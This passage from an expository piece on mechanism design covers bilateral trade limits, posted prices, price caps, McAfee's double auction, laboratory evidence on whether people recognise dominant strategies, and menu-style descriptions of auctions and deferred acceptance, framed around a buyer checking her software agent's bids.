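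### One buyer and one seller

If Ana is the only buyer, no rival bid can set the price. Suppose that her value and Ben's cost, here $100 and $60, are drawn independently and uniformly from $0 to $100. Her value exceeds his cost half the time, and the gap averages $33.3 when it does, so the expected surplus would be $16.7 if every worthwhile trade took place.

A platform could get Ana and Ben to be honest by charging Ana a price equal to Ben's cost and paying Ben an amount equal to Ana's value, because neither could change their own price by lying. But Ana would pay $60 and Ben would receive $100, so the platform would have to cover the other $40. Over many pairs, it would have to cover an average of $16.7 per pair, as much as the whole surplus.

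Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if a buyer's possible values and a seller's possible costs overlap, no mechanism can ensure every worthwhile trade, keep participation voluntary and do without a subsidy. This holds even if honesty only has to be optimal on average, given correct beliefs about the other trader. Without this overlap, a mechanism can achieve all three. For example, if every cost were below $40 and every value above $60, a posted price of $50 would do so.

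Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient*, give the condition that a feasible mechanism has to meet. Let *F* and *f* be the distribution function and density of the buyer's value *v*, and *G* and *g* those of the seller's cost *c*. Among the trades that take place, the average of

[*v* − (1 − *F*(*v*))/*f*(*v*)] − [*c* + *G*(*c*)/*g*(*c*)]

must be at least zero. The two fractions measure how much of the gain the mechanism has to leave with the traders so that buyers don't understate their values and sellers don't overstate their costs. In addition, a higher value must never make a buyer less likely to trade, nor a lower cost a seller.

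With both distributions uniform on $0 to $100, the fractions are 100 − *v* and *c*, and the expression becomes 2(*v* − *c*) − 100. The condition therefore requires completed trades to have an average surplus of at least $50. Making every worthwhile trade fails the condition because the average is only $33.3. The designer's best option is to drop the trades with the smallest gaps until the average reaches $50, which leaves only pairs at least $25 apart. Such pairs occur 28.1% of the time, so the expected surplus is $14.1, or 84% of what making every worthwhile trade would give.

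### Splitting the difference

The double auction between Ana's agent and Ben's can reach that ceiling if it sets the price halfway between their two offers. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed this auction in 1983. In its *linear equilibrium*, the buyer's agent bids two-thirds of the buyer's value plus $8.33, and the seller's agent asks two-thirds of the seller's cost plus $25. Ana's agent therefore bids $75, Ben's asks $65, and the bicycle sells for $70. They trade only if her value exceeds his cost by at least $25, the same cutoff as in the best feasible mechanism. If Ben's cost were $80, his agent would ask $78.33, more than Ana's agent bids, and they would miss a sale with a combined gain of $20.

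The 84% depends on both agents playing this equilibrium, and the same rules have others. If each agent treats $50 as the only acceptable price, neither gains by departing from it, and the expected surplus falls to $12.5. If buyers always offer $0 and sellers always ask $100, nothing is ever sold, and no agent can gain by changing only its own price.

Reasonable beliefs can also prevent a trade. Suppose each agent expects the other to name its true figure. Ana's agent then does best by naming two-thirds of her value, or $66.67, and Ben's agent does best by naming two-thirds of his cost plus $33.33, or $73.33. They don't trade, and a surplus of $40 is lost although neither agent miscalculated. To judge whether $66.67 was a good offer, Ana would have to know what her agent believed about Ben's agent, including what it thought Ben's agent believed about her. Li calls this many-level reasoning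 "fantastical" and doubts that inexperienced participants could find the equilibrium from first principles.

The expected loss also varies with the distributions of value and cost. Liu and colleagues prove that when value and cost are independent, the best feasible mechanism captures at least half of the full surplus, and that for some distributions it captures barely more than half. They call these mechanisms often complex and brittle, because the designer has to tailor them to the exact distributions.

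### Why robust trading comes down to a posted price

A designer who takes Wilson's advice has few options when there is one buyer and one seller. *Robust Trading Mechanisms* (Hagerty and Rogerson, 1987) proved that posted prices are essentially the only mechanisms in which each trader has a dominant strategy, participation is voluntary, and the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays.

*Welfare Maximization in Bilateral Trade* (2026) gives the main reason. If the price Ana pays depended on her own report, she would make whichever report got her the bicycle most cheaply. So her price can't depend on her report, and for the same reason, the amount Ben receives can't depend on his. If the platform passes on to Ben exactly what it collects from Ana, the two amounts are equal, so the price can't depend on either report.

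The price may still be random, provided the platform draws it without looking at what the traders say. The word "essentially" covers some technical conditions on the rule, which Hartline lists. *Nearly Tight Regret Bounds for Profit Maximization in Bilateral Trade* (2025) states the result as an exact equivalence for rules under which a trade either happens or doesn't.

Letting the platform keep money doesn't help much. Suppose a strategy-proof rule with no subsidy produced a trade both when Ben's cost is $20 and Ana's value is $40, and when his cost is $60 and her value is $80. It would then also have to produce a trade when his cost is $20 and her value is $80, since a higher value can't make Ana less likely to buy. In that case, Ana would pay at most $40, because she could report a value of $40 and still get the bicycle. Ben would receive at least $60, because he could report a cost of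 $60 and still sell. The platform would be at least $20 short, which it couldn't cover without a subsidy.

So no such rule can produce both trades. *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade* (2026) uses this argument to show that, for any strategy-proof rule with yes-or-no trades and no deficit, some single posted price produces all the same trades. The exception is partial trade, such as a lottery over whether Ana gets the bicycle. *Robust Trading Mechanisms with Budget Surplus and Partial Trade* (Schwartz and Wen, 2018) constructs a mechanism that lets the operator keep a surplus, allows partial trade and yields higher expected gains than any posted price.

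Posted prices also work when traders reason badly about each other. The economist Vincent Crawford studied traders who think only a limited number of steps ahead when predicting what the other side will do. If the designer can't observe how many steps each trader takes, honest reporting is optimal only under posted prices, which may be random.

In the uniform example, a posted price of $50 leads to a trade when the value is above $50 and the cost is below it, which happens a quarter of the time. In those trades the value averages $75 and the cost $25, so the expected surplus across all pairs is $12.50, or 75% of the full amount. This is about $1.60 less per pair than in the linear equilibrium, but the agents no longer have to guess about each other. Ben's cost is $60, so he refuses $50, and he and Ana miss a sale that they could have made by splitting the difference.

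The platform still has to choose the price. At $80, the average surplus per trade is still $50, but trades happen only 16% of the time, so the expected surplus falls to $8. *Fixed-Price Approximations in Bilateral Trade* (2021) reports that when values and costs follow the same distribution, a price at its median or mean yields at least half of the full surplus. Hartline adds that when values and costs are independent and the seller's median is below the buyer's, any price between the two medians also yields at least half. Without some such condition, no posted price can guarantee any fixed share, even if the platform knows both distributions.

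Ana can check her agent without checking that estimate, because the agent should accept any price up to $100. But she has to check that the price doesn't depend on her report. A platform that lends her an agent could read the $100 limit in her mandate, offer her the bicycle at $99 and call that a posted price. The platform can't have done this if it fixed the price before her agent arrived and showed everyone the same price.

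### Letting one side estimate

Börgers and Li (2018), in *Strategically Simple Mechanisms*, look for a middle ground between posted prices and the endless guessing of the split-the-difference auction. (This is Jiangtao Li, not the Li who defined obvious dominance.) They call a mechanism *strategically simple* if each participant can find an optimal strategy using only a belief about the others' preferences and confidence that the others won't play a strategy that is never better and sometimes worse than another, so participants never need to estimate what the others believe.

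Every strategy-proof mechanism passes, and so do some others, such as the *price cap*. The platform sets the highest permitted price, and Ben's agent can offer the bicycle at or below that price, or refuse to sell. Ana's agent then accepts or declines, which is as easy a choice as with a posted price. Ben's agent has to weigh a higher price against a lower chance of a sale, so it needs an estimate of Ana's value. It doesn't need to know what Ana thinks of Ben, because she will accept any price below her value whatever she thinks of him.

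In the uniform example, a seller's most profitable price is halfway between his cost and $100. Under a cap of $80, a seller with a cost of $20 asks $60 and can sell to a buyer who values the bicycle at $70. A posted price of $80 would have turned that buyer away. Averaged over all buyers and sellers, the expected surplus rises from $8 with the posted price to $12.50 with the cap. Even if a seller misjudges what buyers will pay, the cap never loses a trade that a posted price of the same amount would have made, because the seller can only lower the price.

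The cap can't improve on the best posted price here. At a cap of $50, sellers never want to go lower, so the result is the same as with a posted price of $50. But the platform can work from a much rougher estimate when it sets a cap, because every cap from $50 to $100 yields the same average total gain of $12.5. The level of the cap does affect how that gain is split. At $100, which doesn't constrain sellers, the buyer gains $4.2 on average and the seller $8.3, while at $50 each gains $6.25.

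Börgers and Li prove that in trade between one buyer and one seller, every strategically simple mechanism amounts to a single offer. One side names a price from a permitted list or refuses to trade, and the other side accepts or declines. Alternating offers are not strategically simple, because a refusal leads to further bargaining. Other settings allow more kinds of strategically simple mechanism. For example, a committee chair may pick two options from a longer list and let the members choose between them by majority vote.

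If the platform knows nothing about the distributions, it can toss a coin to decide who makes the offer. Hartline reviews this *random-proposer* mechanism. It guarantees at least half of what the best feasible mechanism would achieve and about 37% of the full surplus, in every equilibrium, for any independent distributions that the traders themselves know. By contrast, Hartline shows that if a mechanism asks for honest reports and must keep honesty optimal under every distribution without running a deficit, it can't guarantee any positive share. Posted prices illustrate the reason, since a price of $50 prevents the sale of an item that costs the seller $10 and is worth $40 to the buyer.

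The table compares these rules in the uniform example.

| Rule | Expected surplus | Share of the full surplus | Who has to estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every worthwhile trade, with a subsidy | $16.7 | 100% | Nobody, but the platform pays in $16.7 on average |
| Split the difference, linear equilibrium | $14.1 | 84% | Both agents, including each other's beliefs |
| Posted price of $50 | $12.5 | 75% | The platform |
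| Posted price of $80 | $8 | 48% | The platform, which has estimated badly |
| Price cap of $80, seller offers | $12.5 | 75% | The platform roughly, and the seller's agent |
| Random proposer | $12.5 | 75% | The agent that makes the offer |

Ben's audit under a price cap is harder than Ana's but manageable. If his agent asked $90 when his cost was $60, he can check what it assumed about buyers against recent sales of similar bicycles. A business that sells hundreds of bicycles has the data for this that someone who buys one every few years lacks. That is a reason to let the business make the offer, with a cap to limit how much it gains from doing so.

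### Many buyers and many sellers

When several buyers and sellers trade identical items, the traders who just miss out can provide a price. Preston McAfee used this idea in a double auction he published in 1992. The auction is strategy-proof, never needs a subsidy, and requires no estimates from the operator or the agents.

The operator lists the buyers from the highest bid down and the sellers from the lowest ask up, and pairs them in that order. Let *k* be the number of pairs in which the bid is at least the ask. The operator takes the midpoint between the bid and the ask in the next pair. If that midpoint is acceptable to all *k* pairs, they all trade at it. If it isn't, the operator drops pair *k*, and the pairs before it trade. Their buyers pay the dropped buyer's bid, their sellers receive the dropped seller's ask, and the operator keeps the difference.

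Suppose that three buyers value a bicycle light at $10, $8 and $5, and three sellers have costs of $2, $4 and $7. The first two pairs would gain from trading, and the third would not. The price is $6, the midpoint of the third pair's $5 and $7. The second buyer will pay up to $8 and the second seller will take anything above $4, so the first two pairs both trade at $6. The total surplus is $12, the most this market could produce.

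Now suppose the buyers' values are $10, $6 and $1 and the sellers' costs are $2, $5 and $6. Two trades are again worth making, but the midpoint of $1 and $6 is $3.50, which is too low for the seller with a cost of $5, so the operator drops the second trade. The first buyer pays $6, the first seller receives $5, and the operator keeps $1. Dropping the second trade loses $1 of the $9 in possible gains.

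As in a second-price auction, a trader's report affects whether they trade but not the price they trade at. In the first example, if the buyer with a value of $8 bids $6.50, she still pays $6. If she bids $5.50, the midpoint is above her bid, so the operator drops her and she misses a $2 gain. In the second example, the dropped buyer could trade only by bidding above $10, and she would then pay $10 for a light worth $6 to her.

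These rules are harder to check from outside than a posted price, because the prices come from other people's reports. The operator earns money only when it drops a trade. In the first example, it could secretly record the third buyer's bid as $0 instead of $5. The midpoint would fall to $3.50, the second seller would refuse that price, and only the first pair would trade. The buyer would pay $8, the seller would receive $4, and the operator would keep the other $4. Neither trader could detect the false bid from their own result.

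An honest operator drops at most one worthwhile trade, always the least valuable of the *k*. Hartline notes that the auction therefore secures at least 1 − 1/*k* of the full surplus, which is half with two worthwhile trades, 90% with ten and 99% with a hundred. The actual loss is often much smaller, because the dropped pair usually has little to gain from trading.

The guarantee improves with *k*, the number of worthwhile trades in the same item, and *k* can be small even on a large platform. Ten thousand listings for used bicycles, each in a different condition, are closer to ten thousand separate markets with one seller each. In each of those markets *k* is at most 1 and the guarantee is zero, so an ordinary auction or a posted price is the better choice. Even with identical items, *k* stays small if the operator clears the market every second and only a few orders arrive between clearings.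 Clearing it once an hour would lose fewer trades, but the agents would have to wait longer.

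## Testing whether people recognise the safe strategy

The case for clock auctions and posted prices rests partly on the claim that people can see that honest play is safe in these formats but tend to miss it in others. Real sales offer little evidence for or against this, because only Ana knows that the bicycle is worth $100 to her. If she bids $90, an observer can't tell whether she is bidding below her value or the bicycle is worth only $90 to her.

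### Auctions with known values

In 1987, John Kagel, Ronald Harstad and Dan Levin avoided this problem by telling each laboratory subject what a virtual prize was worth to them and paying the winner that sum in cash, less the price. Subjects played either ascending or sealed second-price auctions, 30 times in a row with new values each time. If everyone bids honestly, the price in both formats equals the second-highest value. Li reports that the price matched that value in 76% of the ascending auctions and in no more than 20% of the sealed ones, where prices were still far from it after 30 rounds.

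That experiment compared only two groups of bidders in each format. Li ran a larger experiment at Ohio State University in 2015, with 144 subjects in 36 groups of four. It covered three pairs of mechanisms. Honest players should reach the same result under both mechanisms in a pair, but honest play is obviously dominant under only one.

One pair of auctions repeated the 1987 comparison. Because people may already know ascending auctions from elsewhere, another pair added a random surcharge of up to $3 that nobody learned until afterwards. In the sealed version, the highest bidder won only by beating the next bid by more than the surcharge. In the clock version, the price rose by the surcharge after the last rival left, and the remaining bidder had to stay in to win. Honest bidding is still the best strategy in both versions.

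The remaining pair had no bidding. Four players divided up four cash prizes worth up to $1.25 each in random order, either by submitting ranked lists or by picking in turn.

| Pair | Measure of error | Sealed bids or lists | Clock or picking in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary auction, rounds 1–5 | Average gap between second-highest bid and second-highest value | $8.04 | $3.19 |
| Ordinary auction, rounds 6–10 | Same | $4.99 | $1.77 |
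| Auction with surcharge, rounds 1–5 | Same | $3.99 | $1.83 |
| Auction with surcharge, rounds 6–10 | Same | $3.69 | $1.29 |
| Cash prizes, rounds 1–10 | Games that missed the honest result | 36% | 7% |

In the ordinary auctions, an honest winner could expect to make about $4, which was less than the average error in the sealed format. Prices came within $2 of the honest price 31 percentage points more often with the clock than with sealed bids. In the surcharge version, the difference was 28 points.

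The prize game produced the most striking result of the three. An honest list only required sorting four sums of money by size, yet 29% of the lists contained a mistake, most often a swap of the top two prizes. Li repeated the game in 2017 with 404 subjects, who played it once for prizes of up to $15. Groups that submitted lists failed to reach the honest result 40% of the time, compared with 8% for groups that picked in turn. Models in which people misjudge their rivals can't explain these errors, because honesty is the best strategy in each game whatever the rivals do.

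### Taking the clock apart

In a clock auction, unlike in a sealed one, bidders watch a price rise, decide as it rises, and usually see rivals leave. Of these features, only deciding as the price rises makes honest play obviously dominant. In *Why people fail to see their dominant strategy in strategy-proof auctions*, Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch describe an experiment that separated the features by adding three intermediate formats between the two auctions.

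| Format | When bidders decide | What they see | Is honesty obviously dominant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed second-price | Once | Only the results | No |
| Sealed bid, blind replay | Once | Afterwards, a clock that acts on their bids | No |
| Sealed bid, full replay | Once | The same, and when each rival drops out | No |
| Live clock, blind | At every price | The price | Yes |
| Ordinary live clock | At every price | The price, and how many rivals remain | Yes |

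The blind replay has the same rules as the sealed auction, so any difference in results comes from watching the clock. Unlike the blind replay, the blind live clock lets bidders act as the price rises, which is the change Li's theory is about. The ordinary clock adds information about rivals. The full replay tests whether that information also helps people who can no longer act on it.

The experimenters ran all five formats in Berlin, with roughly 70 people in each, and reproduced Li's results for the two standard auctions almost exactly. They then measured how much each feature contributed to the drop in errors after the first three rounds. Watching a clock replay the bids accounted for about half of it. Live bidding added 12%, which could be due to chance. Seeing rivals leave during live bidding accounted for almost 40%, although seeing the same information in a replay had no statistically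 reliable effect. By the later rounds, around 40% of bids in the plain sealed auction exceeded the bidder's value by more than €1, compared with fewer than 20% in every other format.

Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch conclude that people don't look for a dominant strategy, obvious or otherwise, and have to discover it from feedback. People quickly learn that bidding too low is a mistake, but they learn much more slowly that bidding too high is also a mistake. A rising clock limits overbidding because it leads people to think upwards from low prices.

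Li's theory still has some support. In the first round, live bidders missed their values by €6 to €10 on average and sealed bidders by €12 to €15. Nobody had seen a replay yet, so replays can't explain that gap. Familiarity may explain part of it, since live bidders had no such advantage when the surcharge version began, although by then everyone had played ten ordinary auctions. The first round matters most for an occasional buyer like Ana. The result for the cash prizes also stands, with a similar reservation. People who pick in turn can see which prizes have gone, so that format changes what they know as well as how hard they have to think.

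*Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (Zhang, 2026) offers another explanation of why the replay worked. Suppose a bicycle bell is worth $3.50 to Ana, bids are in whole dollars, and a tie means no sale. Her best bid is $4. She has to consider rival bids of $4, $5 and $6 separately to see that it beats $7, but only a rival bid of $4 to see that it beats $5. In that case, bidding $5 would win her the bell for 50 cents more than it is worth to her. She can reach $4 from any other bid through a chain of equally easy comparisons between neighbouring bids. A clock presents these comparisons one at a time, whether the bidder is acting or only watching.

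The replay's benefit could therefore come from easier comparisons or from ordinary learning. Zhang discusses both explanations and proposes a further experiment. The first-round results somewhat favour learning, because bidders whose instructions said that a clock would replay their bids did no better than other sealed bidders until they had watched a replay.

Zhang also argues that a strategy can fail Li's test of obviousness and still be easy to recognise, or pass it and be hard to find, and not only in chess. Suppose two players each choose a number from 0 to 10 and receive that many dollars, plus $20 for every unit of the other's number. Choosing 10 is best, because each step up adds a dollar whatever the other player does. But it fails Li's test, since the worst result of choosing 10 is $10 and the best result of choosing 0 is $200. A Sudoku puzzle passes even the strictest version of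 the test, because a player working alone has no hidden moves to worry about. Zhang has no data on how people play these games, but Li accepted the point about puzzles in 2017, noting that every multiple-choice mathematics quiz has an obviously dominant strategy.

### An obvious mechanism that didn't help

The auction experiments do not show whether a designer can improve play under other rules by looking for obviously strategy-proof versions of them. Brown, Stephenson and Velez (2024), in *Testing the simplicity of strategy-proof mechanisms*, tried this with a rule for dividing a fixed quantity between two people.

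In one example, two teaching assistants share 20 hours of tutoring, and each has an ideal number of hours. If both want ten or fewer, or both want ten or more, they get ten each. Otherwise, the assistant whose ideal is closer to ten gets that ideal number, and the other takes the remaining hours. For instance, assistants who want 17 and 5 hours get 15 and 5. Reporting one's true ideal is a dominant strategy.

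In the obviously strategy-proof version, both people start at ten hours, and each asks for one more, one fewer or no change. If one asks for more and the other for fewer, the division shifts by an hour at a time until either of them stops it. A person who plays honestly moves towards their ideal number of hours and stops there.

Brown and colleagues compared this with three other formats. In one, both people reported privately. In another, one person reported first and the other saw that report before answering. In the third, both could see each other's tentative reports and revise their own until time ran out.

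| Format | Honest play | Intended division reached |
|---|---|---|
| Private reports | 35% | 49% |
| One after the other | 35% of first movers, 37% of second movers | 54% |
| Obviously strategy-proof steps | At most 46% | 44% |
| Tentative reports on view | 50% | 74% |

The stepwise format produced more honest play than private reports but no better results, since 44% for the stepwise format isn't reliably different from 49% for private reports. One reason is that a private report can be wrong and still lead to the intended division. When both people want very few hours, more than half of all possible pairs of reports give them the correct ten hours each. A mistake in the stepwise format more often leads to the wrong division.

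Mistakes also accumulate over a series of decisions. People correctly kept moving towards their ideal 93% to 97% of the time, but only 57% made the right opening move and only 61% stopped when they reached their ideal. When the ideals were 4 and 16 hours, honest play took seven decisions in a row, and only 20% of pairs reached the intended division. Similarly, a software agent that makes each decision correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, would get through a hundred clock prices without a mistake only 37% of the time.

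The evidence that the format with visible reports succeeded comes from only 24 of the 160 subjects, in two sessions. The format also worked partly by making strategy unnecessary, since people could see what the other person was about to report and choose a good reply. They did so 88% of the time. In an auction, showing tentative bids would take away the bidders' privacy and could help them collude.

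### Applying to one university at a time

Another result, on deferred acceptance, conflicts with the theory more directly. In this procedure, each student applies to their favourite university, which provisionally keeps the best applicants it has room for and rejects the others. Rejected students apply to their next choice, and so on until nobody is rejected. Usually students submit ranked lists and a computer carries out these steps, in which case ranking universities honestly is a dominant strategy for the students.

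If students make the applications themselves, step by step, honesty is no longer a dominant strategy. Others can react to what they see, so applying to a less attractive university might set off a chain of moves that helps the student who applied. Honest play is still an equilibrium, but theory predicts it will be no more common than with lists, and probably less common.

Bó and Hakimov (2020), in *Iterative Versus Standard Deferred Acceptance*, found the opposite. Their 288 subjects played 20 rounds in markets of eight students and eight one-seat universities. Those who submitted lists were honest 48% of the time. Honesty rose to 64% when people applied step by step, and to 70% when they also saw the lowest grade each university was currently accepting. The share of stable outcomes, in which no student loses a place to someone with lower priority, rose from 37% to 60% and 65% respectively.

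The typical mistake in all three formats was to skip a university that seemed out of reach. Applicants who apply step by step learn that this plan has failed as soon as the supposedly safe choice rejects them, whereas those who submit a list may never find out whether skipping a favourite was pointless. Bó and Hakimov attribute most of the improvement to this feedback. They also suggest that it might explain the success of clock auctions. If so, hiding rivals' departures should make bidding worse. The blind clock in Berlin did make it worse, although obviousness predicts no such effect.

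The finding may depend on the size of the market. Flip Klijn and colleagues ran a similar comparison with four students and four schools, where everyone knew all the priorities, and found no significant difference in stable outcomes. Bó and Hakimov point out that short lists leave less room for improvement. Li (2021), in *Simplicity in Mechanism Design*, lists their result as one that existing theories of simplicity, including his own, don't explain.

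This weakens the case for using obvious strategy-proofness as a measure of how well people will play. It is still a precise statement of what a participant can work out from a partial description of the rules, which is a separate benefit. A designer who wants people to play well also has to consider how quickly the format reveals their mistakes.

### Mistakes outside the laboratory

People also misreport when their careers are at stake. The American medical match has replaced the algorithm that made honest ranking unsafe. Under the current one, an applicant has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being able to gain by misreporting, according to simulations that Li cites. The match also prominently advises applicants to rank jobs in their true order. Yet when the economist Alex Rees-Jones surveyed applicants, 17% said they had submitted an untruthful ranking. In a later experiment, people who had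 recently gone through the match used the same algorithm with money at stake, and 23% ranked untruthfully.

Researchers usually can't identify such mistakes from the rankings alone, because they don't know what the applicants want. Admissions to graduate psychology programmes in Israel and undergraduate degrees in Hungary are an exception. Applicants there can list the same programme twice, once with a scholarship and once without. Some rank the version without the scholarship higher, although the scholarship is worth thousands of euros.

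An applicant who had no chance of the scholarship lost nothing by ranking it low. She may have done so because she expected not to get it, much as Bó and Hakimov's subjects skipped universities they expected to reject them. But under these rules, asking for the scholarship first would not have hurt her either, so an applicant who underestimates her chances gives up the money for no benefit.

### What to measure in a pilot

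To test whether its users recognise the safe strategy, a platform should begin as Kagel and his colleagues did, by giving test users a known value for the item and paying them according to the result. Without known values, the platform can't tell whether a user's choice was a mistake or reflected their preferences.

The basic measure is the share of people who play honestly from start to finish. Counting single decisions can be misleading, because in Brown and colleagues' stepwise format 68% of decisions were honest but at most 46% of complete sequences were. The platform should also record whether the mechanism produced the intended result, since more honest play didn't lead to better results in that study.

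The size and direction of the errors matter as well. In Bó and Hakimov's experiment, participants who submitted a dishonest list lost €2.37 on average, out of a possible €22, while those who played dishonestly in the basic step-by-step version lost €1.72. In auctions, a pilot that compares a clock with sealed bids has to allow for the fact that the winner of a clock auction never reveals when she would have left. The Berlin experimenters therefore compared only losing bids in both formats.

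Bó and Hakimov found that people with low grades and people whose favourite university was popular were more likely to misreport. Gender and a mathematical field of study made no significant difference. A pilot that gives all its test users strong positions would therefore miss many errors. A pilot should also report first attempts separately if most customers will use the platform only once.

Users who know the rules may still not play the safe strategy, so testing their knowledge can't replace observing their play. Before the first round, Bó and Hakimov paid subjects to work out an allocation by hand. Among subjects who later applied step by step, those who had solved it correctly were 13 to 16 percentage points more likely to play honestly, but there was no significant difference among those who submitted lists. The subjects who submitted lists could carry out the procedure without seeing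 what it implied for their own list. A different explanation of the same rules might help, but testing that would require a separate experiment.

### Playing and checking are different tasks

In all these experiments, people made their own moves with their own earnings at stake. None of them had to judge someone else's bid, which is what Ana does when she reads her agent's log.

Ana's task may be easier. In a second-price auction, she only has to compare the agent's bid with her instruction, which doesn't require the reasoning that laboratory bidders get wrong. But she still has to believe that the instruction was right. Suppose the agent bids $100 and loses to a rival who bids $105. If Ana shares the common tendency to overbid, she may think the agent failed and tell it to bid $110 next time. If the agent did so, its log would match her instruction even though the instruction was bad.

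Good play also does not show that people could explain or check it. Subjects who could see each other's tentative reports replied well 88% of the time, but only half of all their reports were honest. In the other cases, subjects had found a report that worked against the tentative reports they could see. That is enough to earn money at the time, but someone who reads a log afterwards has to know whether the choice was safe before the other side's move was known.

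The replay also helped because people took part in repeated auctions and learned something from each one for the next. A platform could easily replay a sealed auction for Ana after her one purchase, showing the price rise past each losing bid until only her agent was left. Testing whether that would help her judge the purchase would require a different experiment, in which people read logs from several formats, some with planted errors. The experimenters would count how many errors readers catch and how often they object to a correct bid.

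## Explaining the rules so that a person can check them

A platform can't always choose its format. Sellers may insist on sealed bids, and deferred acceptance usually has no order of moves that makes honesty obviously safe. The platform can still change how it explains the rules. In the Berlin experiment, replaying the bids on a clock helped people under the same rules, but only after they had watched a replay. Ana buys only once, so she needs an explanation that works before she buys.

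### A price that the bidder can't move

*Strategyproofness-Exposing Mechanism Descriptions* (Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas, 2022) proposes explaining a mechanism to one participant at a time, in two steps. The first step uses only the other participants' reports to determine her *menu*, which lists everything she could get and at what price. In the second step, she receives the option on the menu that is best for her according to her own report.

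Here are the usual description of Ana's second-price auction and a menu description of it.

| Usual description | Menu description |
|---|---|
| The buyer whose agent bids the most gets the bicycle and pays the second-highest bid. | Your price is the highest bid from anyone else's agent. If your agent bids more than that, you get the bicycle at your price. Otherwise you get nothing and pay nothing. |

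The rules are identical, but the menu description makes the argument for honesty much shorter. Ana in effect faces a posted price she hasn't seen yet. Her bid can't change that price, and bidding $100 gets her the bicycle whenever the price is below $100, which is exactly when she wants it.

Trying to write a menu description is also a good test of the rules. The economist Peter Hammond proved in 1979 that a mechanism is strategy-proof exactly when each participant always receives her favourite option from her menu. The attempt fails for a first-price auction, because Ana's price is her own bid. A small fee can cause the same problem. Suppose the platform adds a charge of 5% of the winner's bid to a second-price auction, and the strongest rival bids $85. Ana pays $90 in total if her agent bids $100, but $89.30 if it bids $86, so honest bidding is no longer her best choice.

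### Why deferred acceptance is harder to explain

Every strategy-proof mechanism has a menu description, but the description may be clumsy. For deferred acceptance with fifty universities, the writer could ask a student to imagine running the whole procedure fifty times, once for each university, listing only that university. Her menu would be the universities that admit her in these runs.

Gonczarowski and colleagues found a description that needs only one run of the matching procedure. The student imagines that the procedure runs without her and that universities make offers to students, instead of students applying. She can have a place at any university that ranks her above the student it ends up with, and she gets whichever of these she listed highest.

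A student's menu can be wrong if it is worked out from applications instead of offers. Suppose Hana, Jon and Kit want to study at North or South, which have one place each. Jon prefers North and Kit prefers South. North ranks Kit first, then Hana, then Jon, while South ranks Jon first, then Hana, then Kit. If Jon and Kit apply without Hana, Jon gets North and Kit gets South. Both universities would rather have Hana, so her menu would include both, but she can't get into either. If she applies to North, it drops Jon, who then applies to South. South drops Kit, who applies to North, and North drops Hana. If the universities make offers instead, still without Hana, North gets Kit and South gets Jon. Both rank their student above Hana, so her menu is correctly empty.

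With this description, each student reads only about her own place, so she can't see that the procedure never gives one place to two people. The usual description makes that clear but makes it hard to see why honesty is safe.

A small change to the usual description of top trading cycles can show both. Suppose Dara, Eli and Finn want to swap bicycles. The operator first carries out every swap that doesn't involve Dara. After that, each remaining chain of people pointing at the bicycle they want leads back to her, so she can have any remaining bicycle by pointing at it. Her wishes had no effect on which bicycles remained. Eli and Finn would each need their own version of the description.

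Gonczarowski and colleagues prove that no similar change works for deferred acceptance. The usual description goes through each student's list from the top, and someone following it on paper only has to keep track of one tentative assignment. Any description that goes through the lists this way and gives both the full outcome and a student's menu needs far more bookkeeping. With equal numbers of students and universities, the bookkeeping grows with the square of that number, almost as fast as copying out everyone's complete list. For a thousand of each, the tentative assignment has a thousand entries and the complete lists have a million.

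### What readers learned from each description

The menu description didn't help bidders when Gonczarowski and colleagues tested it on 200 people recruited online. Each person bid in ten second-price auctions against four simulated rivals. Bids were within 10 cents of the bidder's value 37% of the time after the usual description and 34% after the menu description, a difference that could easily be chance. The experimenters had hoped the menu description would keep people from mistaking the auction for a first-price one, but 18 of its readers made that mistake in the comprehension questions, compared with 8 readers of the usual description.

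The same people also voted in groups of three, where the middle vote won. In the menu version, they read that the winner would be the option closest to their own vote, out of the other two votes and anything between them. With this explanation, honest voting rose from 70% to 80%, and the share of people who voted honestly in all ten rounds rose from 26% to 52%. The explanation helped those who understood it. People who answered every comprehension question correctly on the first attempt voted honestly 87% of the time, compared with 65% for the rest.

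One possible reason for the difference is that the two auction texts are nearly the same, with two sentences in a different order. Another, which Zhang suggests, is that the menu wording presents a choice between buying and not buying at an unknown price, so it doesn't lead the bidder to compare the bids she has to choose between.

*Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants* (Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues, 2024) measured participants' understanding of deferred acceptance separately from how they played. Each of the 542 participants competed with three simulated players for four prizes of different value. Participants read one of five descriptions, completed training on it, submitted ten rankings and then took an 18-question test on whether honest ranking is safe.

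| What participants read | Average test score | Honest rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing about how the prizes are assigned | 54% | 48% |
| The usual procedure in full | 56% | 56% |
| The menu procedure in full | 58% | 50% |
| A textbook definition of strategy-proofness in plain words | 62% | 53% |
| Only that others' rankings determine a set of obtainable prizes, and that you get the one you ranked highest | 71% | 59% |

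People can evidently learn a procedure without seeing what it implies for them. After training on the usual procedure, 76% worked out a full assignment correctly at the first attempt, yet more than half of that group got all five practical questions wrong. One question was whether they should consider the other players' likely rankings when choosing their own. The full menu procedure was harder to carry out (44% succeeded at the first attempt) and did little to improve understanding. The short version worked best, although most of its readers still did badly on the practical questions.

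The descriptions affected play less than they affected understanding, and the experiment was slightly too small to establish most of the differences. But across all five groups, people who scored above 75% on the test ranked honestly 83% of the time, compared with 46% for everyone else. Participants took the test after playing, so this doesn't prove that understanding caused the honesty. Because of how the test was built, the 75% threshold largely separates people who grasped the practical point from people who didn't. Someone who answered all 13 abstract questions correctly and all five practical ones incorrectly would score 72%.

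### Advice that people believe

A platform could tell people to be honest without explaining why. Masuda, Mikami and colleagues (2022), in *The net effect of advice on strategy-proof mechanisms*, tested this at Osaka University with a Vickrey auction for two identical items, which extends the second-price auction to several units. The experimenters gave one group a note saying that they could maximise their earnings by bidding their values, whatever the others did. In the note, they also asked the group to consider whether this advice was true and left them free to ignore it.

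With the note, 46.9% of bids exactly matched the bidder's value, up from 20.6% without it, and 45.3% were too high, down from 63.4%. People who had answered every question about the auction rules correctly benefited more. With the note, 52.3% of their bids matched their value, compared with 36.1% for the others.

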